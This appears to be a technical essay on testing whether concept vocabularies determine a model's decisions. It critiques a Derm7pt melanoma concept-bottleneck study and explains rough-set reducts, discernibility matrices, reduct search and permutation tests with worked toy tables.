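Nápoles and colleagues conclude that the seven criteria discriminate less well for melanoma than for other lesions, but some of the difference arises because melanomas are rarer. Suppose the diagnoses were random and every profile contained two images. A melanoma would then share its profile with a non-melanoma about 75% of the time, while a non-melanoma would share its profile with a melanoma only about 25% of the time. Showing that the criteria describe melanoma especially badly would require comparing the observed percentages with those expected from rarity alone.

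**Concepts in the boundary region.** Three of the checklist's warning signs are more common in inconsistent profiles:

| Concept value | Share of boundary images | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular dots and globules | 79% | 29% |
| Irregular streaks | 39% | 19% |
| Blue-whitish veil | 29% | 15% |

Irregular streaks and the blue-whitish veil are also among the strongest signs of melanoma in the dataset, with melanoma rates of 61% and 62%. The most common combination in the boundary region is irregular dots and globules without a veil, found in 154 of the 306 images. Of all images with that combination, 36% are melanomas. When the veil is also present, the rate is 73%.

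These percentages do not establish which concepts cause the ambiguity, although Nápoles and colleagues describe irregular dots and globules, along with irregular streaks, as the most responsible. In the wolf and dog table, all six boundary photos show pointed ears, compared with two of the other four. Yet deleting the ears column leaves the same four groups of photos and the same conflicts. A concept that is common in the boundary region shows where the vocabulary needs a further distinction, but it may not cause the ambiguity itself.

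### The two filters

Nápoles and colleagues then removed conflicting images from the dataset in two ways. Their symmetric filter deletes all 306 boundary images. Their asymmetric filter deletes only the 170 non-melanomas among them, on the grounds that missing a melanoma is worse than raising a false alarm.

| | No filter | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,011 | 841 | 705 |
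| Melanomas | 252 | 252 | 116 |
| Non-melanomas per melanoma | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| γ reported in the study | 0.697 | above 0.697 | 1 |
| Ceiling reported in the study | 92.1% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Ceiling recalculated from the definition | 92.1% | 100% | 100% |

The reported ceiling for the asymmetric filter is wrong. The filter removes every non-melanoma from the boundary region, so the 50 mixed profiles are left with only melanomas. The other 255 profiles were already consistent. None of the 841 remaining images therefore has a mixed profile, so γ is 1 and the ceiling is 100%.

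The figure of 83.2% (841/1,011) is the accuracy, on the full dataset, of a rule that answers "melanoma" for every boundary profile. That rule is right on the 705 consistent images and the 136 boundary melanomas. The figure is useful to a clinic that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by being this cautious, but it is not a ceiling on accuracy, because the majority rule reaches 92.1% on the same images.

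The mistake also affects how Nápoles and colleagues interpret their experiments. They suggest that one network, ResNet-18, scored low after asymmetric filtering because it was sensitive to the remaining inconsistency. But the annotated table has no remaining inconsistency, so the low score must have another cause.

### Tests on 19 networks

To test how well a hard CBM performs on the filtered data, Nápoles and colleagues trained one with each of 19 backbones. A backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into general features. Eight were from the EfficientNet family, four from DenseNet, five from ResNet and two from Wide ResNet, all pretrained on a large collection of everyday images.

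Seven small predictors on top of each backbone select one value for each checklist criterion, and a small network computes the diagnosis from those values alone. During training, errors in the diagnosis update only this network. The backbone and the concept predictors are trained only on the annotated concept values, so training does not directly reward them for encoding the diagnosis in the concepts. Nápoles and colleagues kept the dataset's official training, validation and test split and applied the filters to each part.

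| Range over the 19 backbones | Symmetric filter | Asymmetric filter |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 0.74–0.90 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Diagnosis F1 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Concept accuracy | 0.45–0.70 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Concept F1 | 0.39–0.56 | 0.43–0.56 |

EfficientNet-B5 had the best diagnosis scores after symmetric filtering, and EfficientNet-B7 had the best F1 after asymmetric filtering. The top accuracy was 0.90, but 83.5% of the 705 images are non-melanomas. If the test images have about the same mix, a rule that always answers "non-melanoma" would score about 0.835, and three of the 19 networks did worse than that.

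The test sets differ between the filters, so the columns cannot show which filter is better. Nápoles and colleagues also did not train or test any network on the unfiltered images, so the experiments do not show whether filtering improves a model or whether any of these networks comes close to the 92.1% ceiling.

### Whether the ceiling applies to a bottleneck model

Nápoles and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no hard CBM can exceed 92.1% accuracy on the unfiltered dataset, and that any CBM with a higher score must be using information that leaks around its concepts. The theorem is correct, but neither conclusion follows from it.

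The theorem covers rules of the form f(c(x)), where c(x) is the annotated concept profile of an image x. A hard CBM instead computes f(g(x)), where g(x) is the profile it predicts. Two images with the same annotated profile can have different predicted profiles, so the CBM can label both correctly even if their true labels differ.

Suppose photo 9 shows a wolf and photo 10 shows a dog. Both have the annotated profile 100, so no rule based on the annotated values can label both correctly. If a hard CBM detects a collar in photo 10 that the annotator missed, it predicts 100 for photo 9 and 101 for photo 10, and it can label both correctly using only the three concepts.

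The Derm7pt study contains a possible case of this kind. Its main example of a conflict is the pair of images described earlier, a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis, each with hairpin-shaped blood vessels as its only recorded feature. Nápoles and colleagues re-examined both images and proposed new values, which they say dermatologists should check. For the keratosis, they kept the hairpin vessels and added regular, localised pigmentation. For the melanoma, they proposed irregular linear vessels and diffuse, irregular pigmentation. These values give the images different profiles, which removes the conflict without adding a concept. A CBM that predicted the new values would get both diagnoses right and could exceed the ceiling by being more accurate than the annotations.

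A high score can also have less reassuring causes, because the model's concept errors may happen to correlate with the diagnosis, or its concept layer may have learned to encode the diagnosis, which can happen even with hard concepts. Accuracy above 92.1% is a good reason to compare the predicted concepts with the annotated ones but does not prove leakage.

In practice, predicted profiles often differ from annotated ones. The best concept accuracy in the study was 0.70, so if errors on the seven criteria were independent, only about 8% of images would have all seven predicted correctly. The ceiling does apply when a clinician replaces all seven predictions with the annotated values, because the CBM then computes its label from c(x). A model that scores 94% on the full dataset with its own predictions would score at most 92.1% after this correction.

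To find the limit for a particular concept layer, one can fill the table with that layer's predicted values and recalculate the ceiling. This limit applies to any final network that receives those hard predictions.

**Other sets of images.** The 92.1% ceiling also applies to all 1,011 images taken together. If the two images with hairpin vessels fall into different parts of the dataset, neither part contains that conflict. The ceilings of the parts, weighted by size, therefore average at least 92.1%, and a test set can have a much higher ceiling. Nápoles and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling varies between parts. Because it varies, their claim about scores above 92.1% is too strong, even for rules that use annotated values.

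Researchers also use different versions of Derm7pt. *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (2023) kept only the 827 images of melanomas and nevi (moles), which excludes the keratosis in the hairpin example. It described them with eight yes-or-no concepts, none of which covers blood vessels. The ceiling for this version could be higher or lower than 92.1% and has to be calculated separately.

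### From diagnoses to a model's outputs

The Derm7pt figures are for diagnoses, and γ could be higher or lower for a model's outputs. For example, γ would be 1 for a model that answered "melanoma" exactly when the annotators had recorded irregular streaks.

If the last column holds a model's outputs, the ceiling is the highest agreement with the model that any rule in checklist terms can reach. One minus the ceiling is then the smallest share of the model's decisions that any such rule can get wrong. Nápoles and colleagues could have calculated this, since they had both annotated concept values and 19 trained networks, but they did not report it.

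### Deleting conflicts or studying them

Nápoles and colleagues consider three responses to an inconsistent dataset. Experts can annotate the images again, which is expensive and may create new disagreements. Researchers can add concepts, but must then annotate every image for the new concepts. They can also delete the conflicting images, which Nápoles and colleagues chose as the most practical option. Nápoles and colleagues argue that contradictory examples undermine a CBM's training, because the model has to learn two diagnoses for the same concept values.

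This argument is weak for the model they built. Its backbone and concept predictors learn only from the concept annotations, so conflicting diagnoses do not affect their training. The symmetric filter nevertheless removes about 30% of the images from that training. Only the small final network receives contradictory examples, and these can still be useful. If three of the four images in a profile are melanomas, the network can learn that the profile probably indicates melanoma.

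Deletion also makes the sufficiency test meaningless, because deleting the boundary region gives γ = 1 for any vocabulary, as long as some inputs remain. In the wolf and dog table, it leaves photos 5 to 8, all of which the model labels "dog", so the rule "always dog" explains every remaining decision. The effect on Derm7pt is milder, but the symmetric filter still removes more than half of the melanomas. A clinic cannot filter its patients this way, because it would need to know each diagnosis first.

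The g3 error of Derm7pt is 80/1,011, so the conflicts could be removed by deleting only the minority images in each inconsistent profile, which would remove 80 images instead of 306. But that would treat the minority labels as mistaken, and a majority can be a poor guide to which label is right. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026) examines a method that flags minority rows as possible errors. A group with 25 rows of each value has no minority and produces no flags, but adding one row of either value produces 25. Two tables with the same g3 error can also differ in how reliable their flags are, because reliability depends on how the counts are distributed over the groups.

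When Le Guilly and colleagues showed conflicting pairs of refrigerated vehicles to thermal engineers, the engineers found three kinds of cause. Some records were wrong, even though the database had passed five stages of quality control. In one pair, a van had been recorded as a truck. Other pairs differed in a feature that the researchers had left out, such as a characteristic of the cooling unit. For the remaining pairs, the engineers could suggest only unrecorded human factors, such as how the driver used the vehicle.

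The engineers should correct any wrong record and add a column for any missing feature. If the cause is unrecorded driving habits, the table cannot settle the question, but the engineers could at least see which measurements would be worth collecting, such as average speed.

Faure--Giovagnoli and colleagues found something similar when they tried to predict a turbine's power output from sensor readings at a French hydropower plant. Many conflicts occurred when the water supply was between 50% and 60% open. Together with the company's experts, they traced these conflicts to periods when the plant produced less power than it should have, a problem the company could correct. From another cluster of conflicts, at certain positions of the turbine's blades, they discovered that a turbine had deteriorated over the years. None of the sensor columns they used measured wear, so the same settings appeared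 in the data with different power outputs at different times.

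## Finding the smallest set of concepts that does the same work

If we delete the ears and coat columns from the wolf and dog table, some profiles merge, but γ stays at 0.4 and the accuracy ceiling stays at 80%. The collar alone does as well as all three concepts on both measures.

A reduct is a subset of concepts that preserves a stated property of the full table, such as its γ, and loses that property if any one of its concepts is removed. The core is the set of concepts that belong to every reduct. In the wolf and dog table, {C} is the only reduct that preserves γ, because no subset without the collar has a γ above 0.2. The core is therefore also {C}.

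A table can have several reducts, and they can differ in size. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets and Boolean reasoning*, give an example with three cars:

| Car | Speed | Colour | Humidity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium | green | high | no |
| 2 | medium | yellow | low | no |
| 3 | high | blue | high | yes |

Suppose the property to preserve is that every car has a different description. Colour alone is then a reduct. Speed and humidity together are another, since the pair distinguishes all three cars and neither column does so alone, but this reduct is twice as large as the first. Many algorithms find a reduct that may not be the smallest.

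### The discernibility matrix

Skowron and Rauszer (1992), in a chapter of Slowinski's *Intelligent Decision Support*, turned the search for reducts into Boolean algebra. Their discernibility matrix lists, for each pair of rows, the attributes on which the two rows differ. To apply it to the wolf and dog table, we first combine the photos with the same profile into one row and record every output that the profile received:

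| Profile (P, G, C) | Possible outputs |
|---|---|
| 110 | wolf, dog |
| 111 | dog |
| 001 | dog |
| 100 | wolf, dog |

Suppose we want a smaller vocabulary that leaves each photo with the same set of possible outputs. It must still distinguish any two profiles that have different sets, so for each such pair we list in the matrix the concepts on which they differ. Profiles with the same set may merge, so we enter a dash for those pairs.

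| | 110 | 111 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | C | | |
| 001 | P, G, C | – | |
| 100 | – | G, C | P, C |

Each entry is a requirement to keep at least one of the concepts in it. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", all the requirements together form the discernibility function:

f = C ∧ (P ∨ G ∨ C) ∧ (G ∨ C) ∧ (P ∨ C).

Any subset that contains C already meets the other three requirements, so they are redundant. Removing them is called absorption, and it leaves f = C, so the collar is the only reduct.

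This works for any table, for two reasons:

1. If a subset of concepts misses an entry, it cannot separate the two profiles behind that entry. They merge, and since their sets of outputs differ, at least one of them gains a possible output.
2. If a subset meets every entry, only profiles with the same set of outputs can merge, so no photo gains or loses a possible output.

A subset therefore preserves the possible outputs exactly when it makes f true. The reducts are the minimal such subsets, meaning that none contains a smaller subset that also makes f true. Logicians call them the prime implicants of f.

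To find the reducts, we multiply out the function into a list of alternatives. Jensen, Tuson and Shen (2014), in *Finding rough and fuzzy-rough set reducts with SAT*, work through a table of eight objects and four attributes, a to d. After absorption, its function is (b ∨ c) ∧ d, which multiplies out to (b ∧ d) ∨ (c ∧ d). The table therefore has two reducts, {b, d} and {c, d}, and its core is {d}.

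The core is easier to find than the reducts, because it consists of the concepts that appear alone in some entry of the matrix. If C is the only concept that separates two profiles that must be kept distinct, every reduct must include C.

One of Skowron and Rauszer's examples resembles the task of explaining a model, because the last columns of its table record a decision-maker's choices. Engineers wanted a computer to imitate the actions of an experienced cement kiln operator. The table lists 13 situations, each described by four condition attributes. Three of the attributes each appear alone in some cell of the matrix, and together they determine every action, so those three form the only reduct and the fourth is redundant.

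The kiln table is consistent, whereas a table of a network's outputs often will not be.

### Why the textbook definition fails

The usual definition of a reduct requires it to separate every two inputs that received different decisions. As Widz and Stawicki (2016) point out in *Generalized Majority Decision Reducts*, no set of attributes, not even the full set, can do this in an inconsistent table. In the wolf and dog table, for example, photos 1 and 4 conflict, so their entry in a matrix of individual photos is empty. No choice of concepts can satisfy an empty entry, so the table has no reduct under this definition.

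Repairing this by skipping the empty entries and separating every pair that the full vocabulary can separate changes the reduct to {G, C}. Photo 1 ("wolf") and photo 10 ("dog") differ only in their coats, so the matrix now has an entry containing only G. A tester who wanted to preserve γ would wrongly conclude that the grey coat is necessary.

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2009), in *Relative reducts in consistent and inconsistent decision tables*, found this kind of confusion in published work, where researchers had applied definitions meant for consistent tables to inconsistent ones. They showed that three common definitions give the same reducts when a table is consistent but can give different ones when it is not. Each property therefore needs its own matrix. With the wrong matrix, an algorithm can miss the reducts it was meant to find or return the wrong ones.

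### Choosing what to preserve

Researchers have proposed many properties that a reduct could preserve. Marzena Kryszkiewicz compared several in 2001, but Zhou, Miao and colleagues say in *Analysis of alternative objective functions for attribute reduction in complete decision tables* (2011) that some of the results needed later correction. They compared 13 definitions and found that only six are distinct on inconsistent tables, and only two on consistent ones.

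The main options differ in which profiles they allow to merge:

| Property to preserve | Profiles may merge if | Reduct for the wolf and dog table |
|---|---|---|
| Positive region | all are inconsistent, or all are consistent with the same decision | {C} |
| Possible decisions | all have the same set of decisions | {C} |
| Accuracy ceiling | all share at least one most common decision | {C} |
| Majority decision, including ties | all have exactly the same most common decisions | {G, C} |
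| Full distribution | all have each decision in the same proportions | {G, C} |
| Every separable pair | all are consistent with the same decision | {G, C} |

Preserving the **positive region** is Pawlak's original criterion, and it suits the question of which inputs have concept values that guarantee the model's output. Preserving γ, the fraction of inputs in that region, is equivalent. Dropping concepts can only shrink the region, so if its size stays the same, its members do too.

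The criterion ignores everything inside the boundary region, which can make it useless. For example, Le Guilly and colleagues' table of refrigerated vehicles had a high ceiling but a γ of 0. γ would still be 0 with no columns, so the only reduct that preserves the positive region is the empty set, which leaves out every feature that made the high ceiling possible.

**Possible decisions.** A tester may also want to know which outputs the concepts rule out. When there are only two possible decisions, this criterion is the same as the previous one, because every inconsistent profile has both decisions. Ślęzak and Dutta (2018), in *Dynamic and Discernibility Characteristics of Different Attribute Reduction Criteria*, note that several criteria coincide in that case.

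The two can differ when there are three decisions. Suppose the model can also output "fox", and it has output "wolf" and "dog" for one profile and "wolf" and "fox" for another. Both profiles lie in the boundary region, so merging them does not change γ. But "fox" then becomes a possible output for the first profile, although the full vocabulary had excluded it. In a skin clinic, merging profiles might hide the fact that a certain combination of features never leads the model to output "melanoma".

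**Majority decision.** To find a short rule that imitates the model on as many inputs as possible, the tester should preserve each profile's majority decision. Zhou and colleagues credit this criterion to Zhang, Mi and Wu's *Approaches to knowledge reductions in inconsistent systems* (2003), whose version also preserves ties. In the wolf and dog table, profile 100 is tied between "wolf" and "dog". Dropping the grey coat would merge it with profile 110 and break the tie in favour of "wolf", so the version that preserves ties keeps the grey coat.

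Widz and Stawicki proposed a looser version that allows a tie to break, and proved that it preserves exactly the accuracy ceiling. The rule "wolf if there is no collar, otherwise dog" agrees with the model on eight of the ten photos, as many as any rule that uses all three concepts.

A matrix of pairs does not work for the looser version. One profile might be tied between wolf and dog, a second between dog and fox, and a third between wolf and fox. Any two share a most common decision, but all three have none in common. Widz and Stawicki instead go through the concepts one at a time and drop a concept if the profiles that merge without it still share a most common decision.

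Preserving γ does not guarantee preserving the ceiling, or vice versa. Suppose one profile has nine "wolf" outputs and one "dog", and another has the reverse. Merging them leaves γ at 0 but cuts the ceiling from 90% to 50%. Merging a profile that has five outputs, all "wolf", with a profile that has three "wolf" outputs and one "dog" leaves the ceiling at 8/9 but cuts γ from 5/9 to 0.

The **full distribution** criterion preserves how often the model gives each output for each profile. Zhou and colleagues trace it to work by Dominik Ślęzak in 2000. In the wolf and dog table, the rate of "wolf" outputs is 3/4 for profile 110 and 1/2 for profile 100. Using the collar alone would replace both rates with 4/6. A distribution reduct also preserves the entropy H(decision | concepts). This criterion suits a tester who wants to compare rates between groups or look for combinations of concepts where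 the outputs are unusually mixed.

**Every separable pair** is the repaired textbook definition and the strictest of the six criteria. Under it, an inconsistent profile cannot merge with any other profile, even one with the same proportions. A subset that satisfies this criterion also preserves the distribution, and a subset that preserves the distribution also satisfies the four criteria above the distribution criterion in the table.

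No criterion in the table keeps pointed ears, since coat and collar already separate all four profiles.

### Accepting a small loss

A long vocabulary may contain concepts that each settle the model's decision on only one or two inputs. An approximate reduct leaves out such concepts, which slightly lowers γ or the ceiling. A common rule requires the subset to keep at least a share 1 − ε of the full vocabulary's score, where the tester chooses ε.

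This rule can go wrong when applied to the accuracy ceiling, because even an empty vocabulary scores above zero. For the wolf and dog table, always answering "dog" scores 60%. If ε is 0.25, the subset needs a ceiling of only 0.75 × 80% = 60%, so the empty vocabulary passes.

*Decision Bireducts and Approximate Decision Reducts* (Stawicki and Widz, 2012) avoids this by comparing gains over the empty vocabulary. The three concepts gain 20 percentage points over "always dog", so if ε is 0.25, a subset must retain 15 of those points. Its ceiling must then be at least 75%, which only subsets that include the collar reach.

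### Pairing concepts with the inputs they explain

An approximate reduct has a score but no list of the inputs it fails on. A bireduct supplies that list by pairing a subset of concepts B with a set of inputs X. In the definition that Stawicki and Widz use, the pair must meet three conditions:

- B separates every two inputs in X that received different decisions.
- No smaller part of B does so.
- Adding any other input to X would create a conflict that B cannot resolve.

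The wolf and dog table has several bireducts, including these three:

| Concepts | Rule | Photos explained | Photos left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | wolf if no collar | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 10 |
| G, C | wolf if grey coat and no collar | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4, 9 |
| none | always dog | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 9 |

The first two rules each agree with the model on 80% of photos, but not the same 80%. Both fail on photo 4, so it is a good place to start looking for a feature that the vocabulary lacks.

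The same concepts can also belong to several bireducts. Stawicki and Widz use a well-known table that records the weather on 14 days and whether someone played sport. Outlook alone (sunny, overcast or rain) explains ten of the days if the rule for rain is "play", and a different set of nine if it is "don't play".

Stawicki and Widz proved that the accuracy ceiling for a set of concepts B equals the share of the table covered by X, the largest set of inputs paired with B in a bireduct. Strictly, this excludes any B with a superfluous concept, such as {P, G, C} in the wolf and dog table, because no bireduct contains such a set. The result holds for every B if the only requirement on X is that B resolves every conflict in it.

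They also define a stricter version, the γ-bireduct, in which B must separate the inputs in X from every input in the table that received a different decision. Each B then has only one possible X, the positive region under B. For the collar, that set is photos 5 to 8.

### Searching for reducts

A computer can try every subset of a short vocabulary. The seven criteria in Derm7pt have 128 subsets. SkinCon's 48 concepts have about 280 trillion, and the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used have about 5 × 10³³, so longer vocabularies need a method that doesn't try every subset.

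Filling in the matrix, finding the core and checking whether a given subset is a reduct remain easy. Skowron and Rauszer showed that each takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of rows. Combining rows with the same profile first saves much of this time. SkinCon's 3,230 images form about 5.2 million pairs, but their 813 profiles form only about 330,000.

Finding the smallest reduct is NP-hard. Skowron and Rauszer proved this by relating it to the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest collection that includes at least one member of every set in a list. Here the sets are the entries of the discernibility matrix. Finding all the reducts can be even harder, because there may be exponentially many. If 48 concepts consisted of 24 pairs of synonyms, and a reduct needed one from each pair, there would be 2²⁴ reducts, or about 16.8 million.

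#### Greedy search

Greedy methods build a subset step by step and never reconsider a choice. QuickReduct, one of the methods that Jensen and colleagues review, starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that raises γ most. It can go wrong when concepts are informative only in combination. In this invented table, the model outputs "wolf" when a photo has either snow or darkness but not both:

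| Photo | Snow | Night | Open mouth | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | W |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | W |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | D |

Snow and night each give γ = 0 on their own. Open mouth gives γ = 1/4 because it occurs in only one photo, so QuickReduct selects it first. It reaches γ = 1 only after adding both other concepts, and returns all three. But the only reduct is {snow, night}, so an explanation based on QuickReduct's answer would include open mouths unnecessarily.

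Jensen and colleagues call such a result a superreduct because it contains a reduct plus something superfluous. The Johnson algorithm, another greedy method, repeatedly picks the concept that appears in the most remaining entries of the matrix. It can also return a superreduct.

Backward search starts with the full vocabulary and removes concepts until it cannot remove any more. It always ends with a true reduct, and in the snow and night table it finds the right one. But it may not find the smallest. If it removes colour first in the table of three cars, it ends with speed and humidity, although colour alone is enough to tell the cars apart.

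For explanations, a sensible minimum is to run a backward pass over the set of concepts a greedy method returns. This removes unneeded concepts with little extra computation, though a smaller reduct may still exist.

#### Exact search

Jensen and colleagues guarantee the smallest reduct by treating the discernibility function as a satisfiability problem, a standard type of logic problem for which fast solvers exist. Their algorithm works as follows:

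1. If an entry contains a single concept, select that concept and delete every entry that it satisfies.
2. Otherwise, pick a concept that appears in many entries. First explore the solutions that include it, then those that exclude it.
3. Abandon a branch once it has used as many concepts as the best solution found so far.

In the table of eight objects, the first step selects d. This leaves only the clauses (b ∨ c) and (a ∨ b ∨ c), and either b or c satisfies both.

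Exact search can still take very long in the worst case, but many real tables are easier. AbouEisha's *Finding Optimal Exact Reducts* simplified tables from a standard machine learning collection before searching them with dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems. For many of the tables, simplification alone found a smallest reduct.

Work on larger tables continues. *Positive region preserved random sampling* (2025) uses random sampling to select features in massive datasets, and *Scalable FPGA Hardware Architecture for Parallel Reduct Computation in Big Datasets* computes reducts on configurable chips instead of in software. *RCC-MAS* (González-Díaz and colleagues, 2025) lists all the "constructs" of a table, which are similar to reducts but also account for what inputs with the same decision have in common.

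Finding the smallest subset of a concept vocabulary is unlikely to need special hardware. Absorption usually removes many of the matrix entries, so an exact solver could probably handle a vocabulary the size of SkinCon's. A tester who uses sampling or a greedy shortcut can check the result with little computation by grouping all the inputs by the selected concepts and recalculating γ or the ceiling. This shows whether the subset preserves the property, but not whether it is the smallest subset that does.

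### When several reducts fit

In the table of three cars, speed and colour are each a reduct for the danger column. The dangerous car is high-speed and blue, while the other two are medium-speed, one green and one yellow, so either speed or colour alone is enough to identify the dangerous car. Most people would choose speed, but they would be relying on what they know about cars, because the table gives no reason to prefer it to colour.

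The same can happen with a model. Suppose we add a fourth concept, "indoors" (I), to the wolf and dog table, and the four photos with a collar happen to be the four taken indoors. Every matrix entry that contained C now also contains I, and the function becomes f = C ∨ I. The two reducts that preserve γ are {C} and {I}. The rules "wolf if no collar" and "wolf if outdoors" agree with the model on the same eight photos.

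The model may respond to collars, to indoor backgrounds, to both, or to something else that occurs with them, such as a lead. The two rules fit the table equally well, but that does not show that the model uses either concept. Their predictions differ only for photos outside the table, such as one of a dog indoors without a collar, so the tester needs the model's outputs on such photos to choose between them.

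The core is no more reliable as a guide to which concepts the model uses. The collar was the core until we added the indoors column, which left the core empty even though the model and its outputs did not change. A concept's being in the core means only that no other concept in the vocabulary can replace it in this table. A concept outside every reduct may also matter to the model. Photos 7 and 8 show a collar and no pointed ears, and the model may output "dog" for them because the pointed ears are missing.

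Scores for individual concepts can also understate the importance of concepts that can replace each other. Pawlak and Skowron define an attribute's significance as the share of γ lost when it is removed. In the original table, removing the collar cuts γ from 0.4 to 0.2, so its significance is 0.5, while ears and coat score 0. With the indoors column added, the collar and "indoors" both score 0, because each can replace the other. Removing both would halve γ, though a reader of these scores might conclude that neither matters. ConceptSHAP, a method for dividing credit among concepts, reduces this problem by averaging each concept's contribution over many subsets.

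An algorithm that returns a single reduct does not show these alternatives. When two concepts are equally good, as b and c are in the table of Jensen and colleagues, the choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on the order of the columns. The procedure of Widz and Stawicki also takes the order of the concepts as an input. Running a search with the columns in several orders is a quick way to check for other reducts. Resampling the photos instead tests whether a reduct depends on a few particular photos.

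Listing every reduct is often impractical. Bar (2025) addresses a similar problem in *Diversity among multiple reducts computation with application to ensemble of classification model*. When combining several classifiers, each built on its own reduct, Bar argues for selecting a few good reducts that differ from one another. The same approach suits explanations. A dermatologist given two short lists of criteria that fit a model's outputs equally well can look for patients whose images would distinguish the lists.

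## Telling real sufficiency from chance and noise

A long vocabulary can give a small table a high γ even when the concepts are unrelated to the decisions. In large tables, the more likely error is a low γ when the concepts do determine the decisions, because one wrong concept value can move hundreds of inputs into the boundary region.

### How a sparse table passes by chance

Suppose a coin toss decides every output, and each of n inputs is equally likely to have any of K concept profiles. The concepts then carry no information about the decisions, but γ will usually be above zero. Its expected value follows in three steps:

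1. Take one input x. Another input conflicts with x if it has the same profile (probability 1/K) and the other decision (probability 1/2). The probability of a conflict is therefore 1/(2K).
2. x lies in the positive region if none of the other n − 1 inputs conflicts with it. These inputs are independent of each other, so the probability is (1 − 1/(2K))^(n−1).
3. γ is the share of inputs in the positive region, so its expected value equals this probability.

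expected γ = (1 − 1/(2K))^(n−1)

For 1,000 inputs and yes-or-no concepts, this gives:

| Concepts | Possible profiles (K) | Inputs per possible profile | Expected γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 7.8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

With 14 concepts, the table looks almost perfectly consistent, although no rule can predict the next coin toss. The expected γ depends on the number of inputs per profile, r, and is close to e^(−r/2), so it takes about six inputs per profile to bring it down to 0.05. Derm7pt has 1,011 images in 305 profiles, and at that density, coin tosses spread evenly across the profiles would give a γ of about 0.19.

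Accidental consistency is more likely when a model makes one decision much more often than others. If a model chooses at random but outputs "dog" 95% of the time, two inputs with the same profile will usually get the same decision, whatever the concepts are. The expected γ for 1,000 inputs and seven concepts then rises from 0.02 to 0.64.

Real profiles also differ greatly in size, and many possible profiles never occur, so the formula is only a rough guide. A tester can get a better estimate from the table.

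### Permutation tests

Düntsch and Gediga (1997), in *Statistical evaluation of rough set dependency analysis*, proposed two tests based on random shuffling. The first checks whether a prediction rests on only a few chance observations. Applied to γ, it works as follows:

1. Calculate γ for the real table.
2. Shuffle the decision column, leaving the concept values in place, and recalculate γ.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 999.
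4. Count the shuffles whose γ is at least as high as the real one. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling keeps the size of every profile and the number of times each decision occurs, so it accounts for differences in profile size and decision frequency. The tester still does not have to assume a probability distribution, which Pawlak and Skowron see as the advantage of rough sets.

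The wolf and dog table is small enough to check every shuffle. There are 210 ways to assign the four "wolf" outputs to ten photos, and 106 of them give a γ of 0.4 or more. The exact p-value is therefore 0.50, and the average γ across all shuffles is 0.31. The same 106 arrangements reach the 80% ceiling, so it is equally weak evidence. Ten photos are too few to show that the concepts have any connection with the model's outputs. With 100 photos in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in a billion would reach a γ of 0.4.

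Düntsch and Gediga's second test examines a single concept within a rule by shuffling that concept's column and leaving everything else in place. The collar is the only reduct of the wolf and dog table, but 134 of the 210 possible arrangements of its column give a γ of at least 0.4. A random column with the same number of collars would therefore do as well 64% of the time.

Düntsch and Gediga applied their tests to three datasets from published rough set studies and concluded that several of the original claims needed modification. They also found possibly significant results that had been overlooked in the original analyses.

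A small p-value is evidence that the concepts and decisions are related, but not that the concepts suffice. In a large table, a γ of 0.1 can be highly significant even though the concepts leave 90% of the decisions undetermined. γ, its average over the shuffles and the p-value are therefore worth reporting together.

The test is also misleading if the tester used the decisions to choose the concepts or cut points. Someone who searches thousands of subsets for a short list with a high γ will probably find one even in shuffled data. To allow for this, the tester needs to repeat the whole search after each shuffle and compare the best γ from the real data with the best from each shuffle.

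Repeating a search 999 times can be slow. Gediga and Düntsch (2002), in *A Fast Randomisation Test for Rule Significance*, reduced the work with a sequential test, which can stop once the result is clear. In the wolf and dog table, about half the shuffles match the real γ, so a few dozen are enough to see that the result is not significant.

*Statistical test for rough set approximation* (Tsumoto, 2002) instead used standard tests such as chi-square and the likelihood ratio, which need no shuffling. But the usual chi-square approximation is unreliable when expected counts are small, as they are in sparse tables.

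### New inputs, larger profiles and stable reducts

Another check is whether the rule works on held-out inputs, which were not used to build it. The tester splits the inputs at random, records the model's majority decision for each profile in the first part, and uses those decisions to predict the model's decisions in the second. The tester needs to report both the share of inputs in the second part whose profile occurred in the first and how often the rule agrees with the model on those inputs.

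With 1,000 coin tosses and 14 concepts, only about 6% of new inputs would have a profile already in the table, and the rule would be right on half of those. The high γ of 0.97 would not help predict new decisions. But if the two parts contain near-duplicates of the same image, the check will be too easy to pass.

A profile with one input is always consistent, so a tester can calculate γ using only profiles with several inputs. In the coin-toss example, this lowers the expected γ from 0.97 to about 0.49 with 14 concepts, and from 0.61 to 0.38 with ten. These values are still high because two coin tosses agree half the time.

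A stricter minimum of five inputs per profile lowers the ten-concept figure to about 0.06, but this result covers only the roughly 2% of inputs in profiles that large. The tester should report this percentage next to the restricted γ.

Even five matching outputs are weak evidence that a profile has no exceptions. If the model's output differs on a fraction q of all inputs with that profile, the chance of seeing no exception among m random ones is (1 − q)^m. With five inputs and an exception rate of 25%, that chance is 24%. It takes 59 matching inputs to rule out an exception rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

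Merging concept values gives larger profiles without more data. For example, a tester could merge "leather collar", "chain collar" and "cloth collar" into "collar". Düntsch and Gediga (1998), in *Simple data filtering in rough set systems*, suggested merging because very detailed tables can lead to rules that rest on a few cases and may be due to chance. Merging can never raise γ, but if γ doesn't fall, it is now based on larger profiles.

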